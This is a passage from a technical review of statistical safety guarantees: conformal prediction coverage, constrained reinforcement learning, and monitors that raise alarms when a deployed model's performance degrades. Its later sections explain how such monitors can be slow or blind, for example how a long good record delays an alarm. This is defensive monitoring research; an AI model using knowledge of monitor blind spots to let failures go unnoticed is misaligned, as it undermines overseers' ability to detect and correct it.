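These are worst cases, and Gibbs and Candès found much better behaviour on real data. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a model refitted on the last five years of prices. With a fixed α_t, coverage (the share of sets that contained the truth) sometimes fell far below 90%, as it did for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if each day's set had an independent 10% chance of missing the truth. But a burst of misses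 can go unnoticed in windows that long, because a run of 23 missed days would lower a window's coverage by only about four percentage points.

A larger step shortens the bursts of misses. With γ = 0.05, the system can miss at most three times in a row when α_t starts at 0.1, and at most 23 times when it starts near the top of its range. But α_t then swings so widely that the sets are often far too large or far too small.

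### Useless sets with perfect coverage

A forecaster can meet a long-run coverage target of exactly 90% without looking at the data, by giving the set of all answers nine times out of ten and the empty set the tenth time. Each prediction is then either uninformative or certain to be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes this "Trivial Predictor" among its baselines as a check on the coverage measure.

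*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) describes the problem as "gap of average versus average of gaps". The trivial forecaster's average coverage matches the 90% target, but at each step its coverage is either 100% or 0%, which is 10 or 90 points from the target. These gaps average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points, however long the forecaster runs.

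With a fixed step, ACI repeatedly returns to this forecaster's behaviour. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) studies a version that moves the score threshold directly. It proves that with a fixed step, even if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the model never changes, the chance that the next set contains the truth is 0% infinitely often and 100% infinitely often. This happens because the threshold's steps never shrink, so chance runs of hits or misses eventually carry it to each end of its range.

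They address this by shrinking the steps over time, for example in proportion to 1/t^0.6. Long-run coverage still approaches 90% on any data, though more slowly. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the model stabilizes, the coverage of each new set also approaches 90%. But a system that has run for a long time adapts slowly. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step of exactly 1/t^0.6, the step after a million predictions is about 0.00025. If the threshold then has to cross its whole range, the system can miss about 4,400 times in a row. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow the developer to enlarge the step again after an apparent change. Each reset loosens the long-run bound, so resets must be rare, which is awkward for a model that changes every five hours.

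Liang and colleagues add up the coverage gaps at each step and try to keep the sum small. Their algorithm holds the threshold fixed while coverage looks right, and checks every recent stretch of predictions for too many or too few misses. Checking only one long stretch could hide a change, because a period with too many misses can cancel one with too few. When the algorithm finds a change, it starts a new calibration. With N abrupt changes in T steps, the sum of the gaps grows roughly as √((N + 1)T), and no method based on the past scores can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The average gap therefore shrinks toward zero over time if changes are rare, but not if they come at a steady rate.

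This result requires independent data, so it does not apply to a system whose answers influence the cases it receives next. The detector in the theorem is also very slow to raise an alarm. If a change occurs early in the calibration round that starts at step 9,841, the detector needs about 7,500 misses in a row to raise one. A developer could lower the alarm threshold, but the proof as stated would not cover the modified detector. A method with better average behaviour at each step can therefore have a much longer worst-case burst of misses than ACI.

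### When the truth arrives late

ACI is adjusted after each miss, before the next prediction, but a forecast for next week can only be checked next week. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ steps splits the method into τ separate copies that run in rotation. With a delay of five, the first copy handles steps 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each copy satisfies the original bound but receives only one step in τ, so the combined bound is τ times as loose. Bursts of misses also become τ times as long. With a delay of ten and every copy at 0.1, the system can miss 230 times in a row.

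If feedback is delayed by a fixed length of time, making more predictions per hour does not make the guarantee take effect sooner. For example, if feedback takes an hour and every copy starts at 0.1, the guarantee that the average error is at most 11% takes effect after about 2,100 hours, or nearly three months.

In practice, the effect of a delay also depends on how long old errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by this memory length. In their simulations, the ratio predicted interval quality well when successive errors resembled each other, less well when only the size of the errors persisted, and poorly when the process jumped between regimes.

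### What enforcement costs when nothing goes wrong

Enforcing long-run coverage protects a developer against bad data. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) works out what the developer loses by enforcing it when the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution. The paper requires the average error to be within κ/T^β of the target after any number of steps T, on any data. A larger β makes the requirement stricter, and ACI with a fixed step meets it with β = 1.

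They then compare the method with an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution and whose every set has exactly a 90% chance of containing the truth. The cost is the number of steps at which the truth lies in one forecaster's set but not in the other's. The smallest cost that any method can guarantee grows as √T if β is at most 1/2, and as T^β if β is larger. ACI with shrinking steps pays more, T^((1+β)/2). For a million predictions, with all constants set to 1, the figures are:

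| β | Permitted deviation in the number of misses | Smallest possible cost | Cost of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,800 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 15,800 | 126,000 |

The transition at β = 1/2 comes from chance. Even the ideal forecaster's number of misses typically deviates from 10% of T by about 0.3√T, which is 300 misses when T is one million. A requirement that permits much larger deviations rarely affects the method, while one that permits a deviation of only 63 repeatedly forces it to depart from the ideal sets. The √T that remains under loose requirements comes from having to learn the distribution, and it would be there even without a requirement.

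Gui and colleagues reach the smallest possible rate with a simple rule. The system uses ordinary conformal sets, but gives the full set when another miss would break the upper limit and the empty set when another hit would break the lower one. The empty set makes little sense for safety, since it forces a miss because the system has been right too often. However, their result for unequal limits shows that a strict upper limit does not raise the rate if the lower limit is loose enough.

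Liu requires only that misses never exceed 10% of the predictions so far. One miss in the first nine predictions would break this limit, so the first nine sets must contain every possible answer. Liu measures the total extra size of the sets compared with the best sets for a 10% miss rate. Under suitable conditions, the lowest achievable total grows as log T if it matters only at a known final step T, and as T^(1/3) if the expected total has to stay low at every step up to T. If one takes the largest total reached in each run, the average over runs grows as √T. All three grow more slowly than T, so the extra size per prediction tends to zero.

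In an experiment on California house prices, Liu found that ordinary ACI exceeded the limit in every run, by up to 12 misses. A guard that gave the full set whenever another miss would break the limit prevented every violation and made the intervals only 2.9% to 4.1% longer. Liu had shuffled the data, so the increase in length could be much larger under drift. Like any limit on a running average, this limit allows many misses close together after a long run of hits.

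### A bound on the risk at every moment

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, bound the risk of each prediction instead of the average. For a 10% limit and a 5% error probability, their guarantee is

P(the current rule's risk is at most 10% at every t ≥ 1) ≥ 95%.

The risk is the probability that the current rule will miss on a new case. It can also be the probability that a filter lets through a harmful response from a language model.

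The method starts with the full set and shrinks the sets as evidence comes in. For each size setting, the null hypothesis is that its risk is at least 10%. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1, and after each case the method multiplies it by 1 + λ(0.1 − loss). The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is a stake chosen in advance. With λ = 0.5, a hit multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and a miss multiplies it by 0.55. The system may move past a setting only when the evidence against its null hypothesis reaches 20.

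To reach any setting with a risk above 10%, the system must first move past the setting whose risk is exactly 10%. That setting's null hypothesis is true, so by Ville's inequality the probability that its evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The proof needs only this one e-process, however many settings there are. But the system can be slow to move past safe settings. Even with the best stake, it needs about 180 cases to move past a setting with a true miss rate of 5%, and over 5,000 for one with a rate of 9%. Xu and colleagues reduce the labelling work by checking only some of the cases, chosen at random with known probabilities, and giving each checked case more weight to compensate.

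The guarantee is far stronger than ACI's. In the 95% of runs where it holds, every prediction has at most a 10% chance of missing, so the probability of 23 misses in a row from a given step is at most about 10^−23. But the proof requires independent cases from one distribution and a fixed underlying model. Xu and colleagues left changing data and an anytime version of ACI to later work.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an explicit safety margin for the same kind of guarantee. The paper shows that without a margin, ordinary conformal prediction with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target has a 48% chance of producing sets that miss more than 10% of the time. The margin shrinks as √(log log n / n), like the width of a confidence sequence, and the authors prove that a margin that shrinks faster would not preserve the guarantee. With a 10%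 limit and a 90% probability that it always holds, their formula gives sets containing every possible answer for the first 52 cases. It permits an observed miss rate of up to 6.6% after 1,000 cases and 9.6% after 100,000. The method can handle a change in the data if the developer knows exactly how the new distribution differs from the old one. Hultberg and colleagues also leave models that update themselves to future work.

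A developer can partly get around the fixed-model requirement by starting again with every version. Covering a year of Cursor's checkpoints requires an evidence threshold of 35,040, and at that threshold, moving past a setting with a 5% miss rate takes about 630 checked cases per checkpoint instead of 180. This is practical if checking takes little work, but the cases within each five-hour period must still be independent draws from one distribution, and the model must not change during that period.

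No method can drop all assumptions about the data and still bound the risk of every prediction. If outcomes can follow any pattern, the next one can always fall outside the set, unless the set contains every possible answer. ACI avoids this problem by bounding only the average miss rate, so it can adjust after misses occur. That guarantee is reasonable for a demand forecast, where an error does little harm and is soon visible, but poor for a filter on harmful responses, because 2,000 correct decisions do not undo the harm from 200 failures in a row.

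## Reinforcement learning agents that must respect a cost limit

A prediction set that misses the truth does not alter the next case. An agent's actions do change the situation it faces next, and their costs, such as fuel, money or damage, add up. Researchers usually model this as a constrained Markov decision process. At each of H steps the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and pays a cost c. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and one run of H steps is an episode. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

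E[c(1) + … + c(H)] ≤ B,

where B is the budget.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this constraint is popular because it has the same form as the reward. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore maximise the expected total of reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the weight given to cost. Primal-dual methods do this while raising λ when the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the agent stays below the limit.

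A limit on expected cost only weakly constrains single runs. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and a cost of 10 in the rest. Its expected cost is 1, so it meets a budget of 1, but 10% of its runs cost ten times that budget. A developer can instead set a much stricter budget on the expected number of unsafe steps, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most that number. Limiting it to 0.01 therefore limits the probability to 1%. But this also rules out some acceptable policies. A policy that enters an unsafe state in one run out of 1,000 and stays there for 20 steps has an expected number of 0.02, which is over the limit, although its probability of entering an unsafe state is only 0.1%.

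Other constraints limit single steps, or the probability of danger, or the running total:

| Constraint | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c(1) + … + c(H)] ≤ B | Rare runs that cost many times B |
| Expected instantaneous cost | E[c(h)] ≤ b at every step h | Rare steps that cost many times b |
| Chance of danger | P(an unsafe state at any step) ≤ α | Any amount of danger in a fraction α of runs |
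| Certain instantaneous cost | P(c(h) ≤ b) = 1 at every step h | A total of up to b × H |
| Anytime cost | P(c(1) + … + c(k) ≤ B for every k ≤ H) = 1 | Spending the whole budget in one step |

### A budget that holds at every step

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies the anytime constraint in the last row. If costs are never negative, limiting the final total is enough, because the running total can't fall. Requiring the limit to hold "for every k" matters when an agent can recover some of its costs, as a car does when it refuels. A car with a 50-litre tank that needs 60 litres to reach the next filling station will run out on the way, however much fuel is available there.

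To respect such a budget without wasting it, a policy must remember how much it has spent. Suppose an agent takes two steps with a budget of 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can work, which earns a reward of 100 and costs 1, or rest, which earns and costs nothing. An agent that remembers the first cost works only if that cost was 0, so it earns 50 on average and never overspends. An agent without this memory must always rest to be sure of staying within the budget, so it earns nothing. If the budget applied only to the expected cost, the agent without memory could work with probability 1/2. It would also earn 50 on average, at an expected cost of 1, but its actual cost would exceed 1 in a quarter of runs.

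McMahan and Zhu therefore replace each state with a pair: the state and the cost so far. They build the set of pairs forwards from the start, where the cost is 0. At each pair they allow only actions that keep the total within B whatever cost they incur, and they add the pairs these actions can lead to. Some pairs may have no allowed action, and the planner avoids them by working backwards from the last step. Any standard algorithm can then solve the enlarged problem, since the budget is now built into the choice of actions.

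The number of pairs can become very large. If each step either adds nothing to the total cost or adds an amount that differs from step to step, the number of possible totals can double with every step, reaching 2^15 = 32,768 after 15 steps. The exact method took about a minute on a problem of this size. If costs are in whole cents, many of the totals coincide and the problem stays manageable.

Finding the best policy under an anytime cost limit is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP. This is because the problem includes the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Suppose the agent decides at step i whether to take item i, with the item's value as the reward, its weight as the cost, and the weight limit as the budget. The best policy then selects the best set of items. With two budgets, it is NP-hard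 even to find a policy that respects both.

The problem becomes much easier if the agent may exceed its budget B by a small amount ε. McMahan and Zhu round the recorded total down to a multiple of ε/H at each step. Each rounding removes at most ε/H from the record, so a policy that appears to stay within B never exceeds B + ε, and it earns at least as much reward as the best policy that respects B exactly. If the largest possible cost is not too high, the computing time grows only polynomially. With a permitted overspend of 10%, the method handled 100 steps in about two seconds. A developer who can't accept any overspend can give the planner a budget of B − ε instead. In principle this can lose a lot of reward, since a task that costs exactly B becomes impossible, but in McMahan and Zhu's tests the stricter policies earned almost as much.

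All of this concerns the finished policy. McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent could stay within the budget while learning such a policy, as a system that learns in use would need to.

### Violations that cancel out

Most work on safety during learning returns to expected costs. The agent runs one policy for an episode, studies the results and chooses the policy for the next. Let v(k) be the expected cost of the policy in episode k minus the budget, so that a positive value is a violation. After K episodes,

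soft violation = max(0, v(1) + … + v(K)),

hard violation = max(0, v(1)) + … + max(0, v(K)).

Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones in the soft measure but not in the hard one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) illustrates the difference with costs that alternate between −1 and +1. After a million rounds, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 500,000. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) objects to such cancelling because avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. The soft measure also lets a learner offset a long run of unsafe episodes with a million earlier cautious ones, as a forecaster can with long-run coverage.

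These theorems also bound the regret, which is the total expected reward the learner loses compared with the best policy that respects the budget. A typical bound grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 after a million episodes, or 0.001 per episode, so the average goes to zero even though the total can grow without limit. Even a bound of order √K on the hard violation allows about 1,000 consecutive episodes that each exceed the budget by 1, and longer runs allow longer streaks.

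Wei and colleagues study a learner that starts with no known safe actions. They require every step to be safe and add up the violations of the actions the agent takes, a total called the hard violation. Their algorithm keeps both the regret and the hard violation at order √K over K episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can make the violation grow more slowly. The algorithm deliberately tries risky-looking actions in the early episodes to learn quickly which ones are unsafe. This makes sense if early and late mistakes are equally harmful and none is catastrophic.

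*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) extends the √K rate to problems with very many states in which the rewards and costs keep changing. It assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. An adversary may choose new reward and cost functions for every episode. The best earlier algorithm for a similar problem had bounds of order K^(3/4), which is about 32,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K. The new algorithm achieves √K for the regret and the soft violation, and a modified version achieves it for the hard violation too. The algorithm penalizes cost more heavily as the accumulated violation grows, and the modified version does not let safe episodes offset violations in that total.

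The theorem requires the learner to see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, including the costs of actions it did not take. It also requires at least one policy that respects the limit in every episode, and it measures regret against the best such policy. If the comparison policy only has to respect the limit on average over the run, no algorithm can make both regret and violation grow more slowly than K.

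*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only the results of its own actions. If the costs come from a fixed distribution, the algorithm keeps both the regret and the hard violation at order √K. If an adversary chooses the costs, it keeps the soft violation at order √K but guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward possible without the constraints. The parameter ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraints in its worst situation. For example, a margin of 0.25 guarantees 20% of that reward.

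### Zero violation with a known safe policy

A learner can avoid violations altogether if it starts with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove that it can then satisfy

P(expected cost of the policy in episode k ≤ B for every k ≤ K) ≥ 1 − δ

while the regret still grows only as √K.

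The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and its uncertainty about the results shrinks as one over the square root of that count. It adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the estimated costs, which makes it pessimistic about safety, and to the estimated rewards, which makes it optimistic about unexplored actions. At first it repeats the known policy. Once the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost has fallen to halfway between its true cost and the budget, the learner runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, and more policies qualify as its uncertainty shrinks.

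Learning can be extremely slow. The main term of the regret bound is H³√(S³AK)/m, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of episodes and m the margin by which the known policy stays under the budget. With ten steps, ten states, four actions and a margin of 1, the bound is about 63,000√K if we ignore constants and logarithms. The largest possible regret is 10K, so the bound is uninformative until the learner has run about 40 million episodes.

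If the learner knows only that some strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is, Liu and colleagues can still keep the soft violation below a constant, however long the run. Their learner exceeds the limit at first and then aims slightly below it to compensate. Stradi and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, achieve a constant hard violation, where staying below the limit later does not offset earlier violations. Their algorithm searches for a strictly safe policy for a limited number of episodes and avoids violations from then on. The bound on the length of this search grows as 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is now the largest margin by which any policy meets the limits, so halving the margin multiplies the bound by 16.

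"Zero violation" in these theorems means that no policy has an expected cost above the budget. The policy that costs 10 in every tenth run would pass in every episode. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for a known safe policy can behave in much this way. In its first episode it tosses a weighted coin to choose between the known policy and an untested one that picks actions at random. Suppose the budget is 1, the known policy costs 0.5 and the highest possible cost is 10. The algorithm then uses the untested policy with probability 5.3%, because even in the worst case the expected cost is

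0.947 × 0.5 + 0.053 × 10 = 1.

The episode counts as safe, although it has a 5.3% chance of running an untried policy whose cost may be ten times the budget. The theorem bounds only the probability that some policy's expected cost exceeds the limit in any of the K episodes.

### A learning method that can stop after any update

Large models have too many states for such counting, so developers instead adjust the policy's parameters in small steps. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proposes a method of this kind that should return a safe policy whenever someone stops it. The method is based on safe gradient flow, a continuous path through the parameters that improves the objective without leaving the safe region.

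Let θ be the current parameters, J(θ) the expected reward and C(θ) the expected cost minus its limit, so that a policy is safe if C(θ) ≤ 0. Both expectations give later steps less weight. Each update has three steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy, and use them to estimate C(θ) and the gradients of J and C.
2. Find the new parameters y that maximise (gradient of J)·(y − θ) − |y − θ|²/(2h), subject to αh·C(θ) + (gradient of C)·(y − θ) + |y − θ|²/(2h) ≤ 0.
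3. Replace θ by y.

Here α and h are positive settings with αh below 1. If h is small enough for the curvature of C, then C(y) is at most C(θ) + (gradient of C)·(y − θ) + |y − θ|²/(2h). Combining this with the constraint in step 2 gives

C(y) ≤ (1 − αh)·C(θ),

so a safe policy always leads to another safe policy. With αh = 0.5, for example, a policy that is 10 below the limit leads to one that is at least 5 below it, and the next is at least 2.5 below. The method may use up part of the remaining margin at each update, but never all of it.

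When a step towards higher reward satisfies the cost limit, the method takes it. Otherwise, it usually combines the reward and cost gradients, using a weight that it recalculates at every update. A primal-dual method instead adjusts this weight gradually, so it exceeds the cost limit while the weight on cost is too low.

The estimates in step 1 contain errors, so the guarantee for each update holds only with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The number of episodes it requires grows roughly as one over the square of the remaining margin, so a policy twice as close to the limit needs about four times as many. To keep the total chance of failure over 1,500 updates within 5%, a developer can divide that 5% among them. With 800 parameters, this raises the number of episodes per update by a factor of only about 1.7, because the number depends on the logarithm of δ. Some other methods avoid this repeated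 estimation by certifying a whole region of safe parameters in advance.

The required number of episodes also depends on the estimates. Mestres and colleagues suggest running more episodes if the first batch is too small. But the error bound behind their guarantee assumes a number of episodes fixed in advance, so adding episodes until the condition holds is a form of repeated testing. A confidence sequence would solve this problem, but it would need somewhat more data.

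One test of the new method used a simulated robot that had to reach a target among five obstacles. Over 1,500 updates with 100 episodes each, 99.96% of the policies were safe according to the estimated cost. The rate was 99.88% for an established method, Constrained Policy Optimization, and 27% or 85% for a primal-dual method, depending on the initial weight it gave to the cost. The new method also earned the highest reward. In a second test, a robot that steers like a small car started with a random and usually unsafe policy. With the new method it recovered quickly, and 99.83% of its policies were safe.

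A "safe" policy in this experiment could still hit obstacles quite often. Mestres and colleagues designed the cost so that, if later steps counted as much as earlier ones, a safe policy would avoid collisions with probability above 1 − βT, where T is the number of steps and β is a setting. For the first robot, β = 0.01 and T = 50, so the bound is only 50%. For the second robot, β was 0.05, which makes the bound negative and therefore guarantees nothing. The policies probably did much better, since their preferred directions pointed away from the obstacles. But the theorem only bounds the probability, at each update, that the expected cost exceeds its limit, not the probability that the robot ever crashes.

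### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

The gradient method controls how a policy changes during training. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a new policy from any training process and restricts it during use. The method needs a reference policy whose risk is already acceptable, along with the probabilities that both policies give to each action.

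Write π₀(a) for the probability that the safe policy takes action a in a given situation, and π₁(a) for the new policy's probability. The restricted policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), β·π₀(a)).

The cap β limits how much more often the new policy can take an action than the safe policy did. A very small cap reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

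For example, suppose a model can give a cautious answer, which is harmful 1% of the time, or a bold one, which is harmful 10% of the time. The safe policy gives the bold answer 10% of the time and has a risk of 1.9%. The new policy gives it 80% of the time and has a risk of 8.2%. If the developer accepts a risk of 5%, the right cap is 1.6. The cautious answer then has a weight of 0.2 and the bold answer a weight of 0.16, so the restricted policy gives the bold answer 0.16/0.36, or about 44%, of the time and has a risk of 5%.

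The developer doesn't know these risks and has to find the cap from the safe policy's record:

1. Start with a cap so small that the restricted policy is almost the safe one.
2. Estimate the restricted policy's risk by giving each recorded case a weight equal to the restricted policy's probability for that action divided by the safe policy's.
3. Add one imaginary case with the highest possible loss and the largest possible weight.
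4. Raise the cap and repeat until the estimated risk exceeds the target, then keep the last cap that passed.

The imaginary case stands in for the next, unknown one, and its effect is large when data are scarce. With the 100 recorded cases in the example, it would add about four percentage points to the estimated risk at a cap of 1.6, so the method would choose a lower cap. The order of the search also matters, because a developer who tried every cap and chose the largest that looked safe could pick a dangerous one by chance. The system can use the restricted policy without retraining by drawing actions from the safe policy and rejecting some of them at random. In later rounds the data come from several earlier policies, and the weights correct for the mixture.

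The guarantee is a bound on an expectation:

E[loss in the next round] ≤ α + max(α, M − α)·ε,

where α is the target, M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single recorded case. With α = 5%, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is just under 6%. The expectation averages over situations and over the data that set the cap, so an unlucky record can produce a policy with a much higher risk. The theorem also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and that the weights are exact. Exact weights would require a sum over every possible order of the data, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

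Experiments tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a model chose which data points to learn from while trying to avoid a forbidden region. On all three datasets, the method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without the restriction. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Over 80% of the proposals soon became unusable without control, but the rate stayed near the target with it. Targets above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A third experiment tested a related method that filters false claims out of medical answers. The method kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

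A policy that may fail in 60% of trials is acceptable when a failure only wastes a simulation. A deployed agent needs a far lower target failure rate, and the bound is less useful at that level. Dividing an error budget of 5% equally over 1,000 rounds leaves a target of 0.005% per round, which the safe policy would already have to meet. The additional term in the bound would also be almost equal to ε, so the cap would have to be nearly independent of any individual case in the record.

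## Monitoring a deployed model for harmful change

Unlike conformal policy control, which limits what a system may do, a monitor only raises an alarm when the system's performance gets worse, so that people can retrain or withdraw it. A useful monitor rarely raises false alarms and has a short detection delay, but most published guarantees cover only false alarms.

### An alarm when two bounds cross

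Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, set out a design on which many later monitors build. The operator chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss, r(0) before release and r(t) at step t after it. The monitor then works as follows:

1. Before release, use labelled test cases to compute an upper bound U on r(0). The bound may fail with probability 2.5%.
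2. After release, whenever a true answer arrives, update a lower bound L(t) on the running risk, (r(1) + … + r(t))/t. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the probability that it ever exceeds the running risk is at most 2.5%.
3. Raise an alarm when L(t) is greater than U plus a tolerance.

Suppose the running risk never exceeds r(0) by more than the tolerance. While both bounds hold,

L(t) ≤ running risk ≤ r(0) + tolerance ≤ U + tolerance

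at every t, so the monitor stays silent. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

The tolerance separates harmful changes from harmless ones. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, set a tolerance of 10 percentage points, and fed it distorted images. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise an alarm. Moving them sideways did, although a person would hardly notice the difference. A test for any change in the data would have raised an alarm for all of these distortions.

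The method allows the data to drift in any way, but each case must be independent of the others, which rules out a system that influences its own inputs. The bounds also make the monitor less sensitive. In a simulation with 1,000 test cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the measured rate after release had to rise by more than about 7.5 points before an alarm was possible.

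The theorem limits only false alarms, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The running average can also hide a recent decline in performance. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 100,000 decisions, and then the rate jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running risk passes the 10% limit only after another 25,000 decisions, about 7,500 of them wrong. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so an alarm would count as false. If the jump comes after 1,000 decisions, the delay is only 250 decisions.

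### How a good record delays the alarm

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the running average. Their null hypothesis is that at every step the expected loss, given the past, is at most a limit ε. The evidence against it starts at 1, and after each decision they multiply it by

1 + λ(loss − ε),

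where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/ε and depends only on earlier data. This is an e-process like the monitor in the first section, so an alarm at 1/δ has at most a probability δ of ever being false, even if the cases are dependent and the data shift in unknown ways. In the example above, a jump to 30% breaks the null hypothesis at once.

A good record still delays the alarm, as it did for the monitor in the first section. Timans and colleagues work out the worst case, in which the system makes no errors for T steps and then exceeds the limit by μ. With small stakes, the logarithm of the evidence falls by about λε per step before the change and rises by about λμ per step after it. The delay is therefore roughly

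Tε/μ + ln(1/δ)/(λμ).

If the limit is 10% and the error rate rises to 30% after 1,000 error-free steps, those steps add about 500 steps to the delay. The running average would take equally long to pass 10%.

A monitor can avoid losing evidence by betting nothing while the past error rate is below the limit, and Timans and colleagues choose their stakes this way. But if they calculate the rate over the whole history, it takes the same 500 steps to rise above the limit, and betting starts only then. They also try calculating the rate over a recent window. This does not weaken the guarantee if the window affects only the stakes, because each stake still depends only on earlier data.

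A window of 50 steps reduced the average detection delay from 1,416 steps without a window to 394 on data from a ship's gas turbine. The monitored model predicted the turbine's condition from its readings, and the predictions became worse as the turbine slowly wore out.

In another experiment, Timans and colleagues tested a detector of unfamiliar images while the share of such images rose in stages. They tracked about 100 settings of the detector at once, with a limit of 10% on both the error rate and the probability of a false alarm. A plain average of the last 50 errors took 77 steps to raise an alarm, but for 71% of the settings it raised false alarms in more than 10% of runs. The betting test took 349 steps and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. A test similar to Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds took 833 steps. The absence of false alarms suggests that both tests were more cautious, and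 therefore slower, than the 10% limit required.

The detector's operator could respond to an alarm by switching to a setting that has not yet raised one. The guarantee does not cover this switch, because it holds for each setting separately. With 100 settings, some may have avoided an alarm only by chance.

### Restarting the evidence

Another way to deal with a long good record is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The probability of a false alarm at some point is then no longer small. But Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the mean time until the combination's first false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/δ.

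With e-processes, the monitor can add up the evidence from all the starting points. Statisticians call such a sum an e-detector. Let S(t) be the sum at step t. Each new factor multiplies the old sum and the new process, which starts at 1, so

S(t) = (S(t − 1) + 1) × factor at step t.

Under the null hypothesis, each step adds at most 1 to the expected sum. If the monitor raises an alarm at the first step τ at which S reaches c, then

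c ≤ E[S(τ)] ≤ E[τ],

and the average run length is at least c. The same argument, stopped at step n, shows that the probability of a false alarm in the first n steps is at most n/c.

The monitor from the first section multiplies the evidence by 10.9 after a failure and by 0.9 after a success. During a long run of successes, S settles at 9 instead of falling towards zero. Four failures in a row then raise it to 109, 1,199, 13,080 and about 142,600. With c = 100,000, the fourth failure raises the alarm, however long that run lasted.

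Farran's method from the same section also restarts at every step, but gives later starts smaller weights so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. The table shows how many failures in a row each method needs to raise an alarm.

| Scheme | False-alarm guarantee | After 1,000 successes | After 1,000,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process from the start | At most 5% ever | 46 | About 44,000 |
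| Restarts with shrinking weights | At most 5% ever | 7 | 12 |
| Restarts with equal weights | Average run length of at least 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

Most of the improvement comes from restarting, and keeping the lifetime guarantee adds only a few failures. Under the weaker guarantee, how often false alarms occur also depends on how many decisions the system makes a day. At 1,000 decisions a day, an average run length of 100,000 means a false alarm about every 100 days at worst. At Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day, it could mean one every 22 seconds.

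In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested restarting on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, with the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, had average detection delays of 985, 685 and 514 steps. Restarting it at every step, with an average run length of 20,000, cut the delays to 224, 163 and 107 steps. Restarting also took around ten times as long to compute, because the monitor needs a separate confidence sequence for every starting point. The sum of e-processes needs only one addition and one multiplication per step.

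### Too few labels, or none

All these monitors need the true answers, which may arrive months later or never. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs alone. They flag every case whose predicted error is above a threshold and monitor the share of flagged cases, rather than relying on the size of the predicted errors. They choose the threshold on labelled data to catch as many large errors as possible while ensuring that at most about 20% of flagged cases have small actual errors.

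The method relies on the inequality

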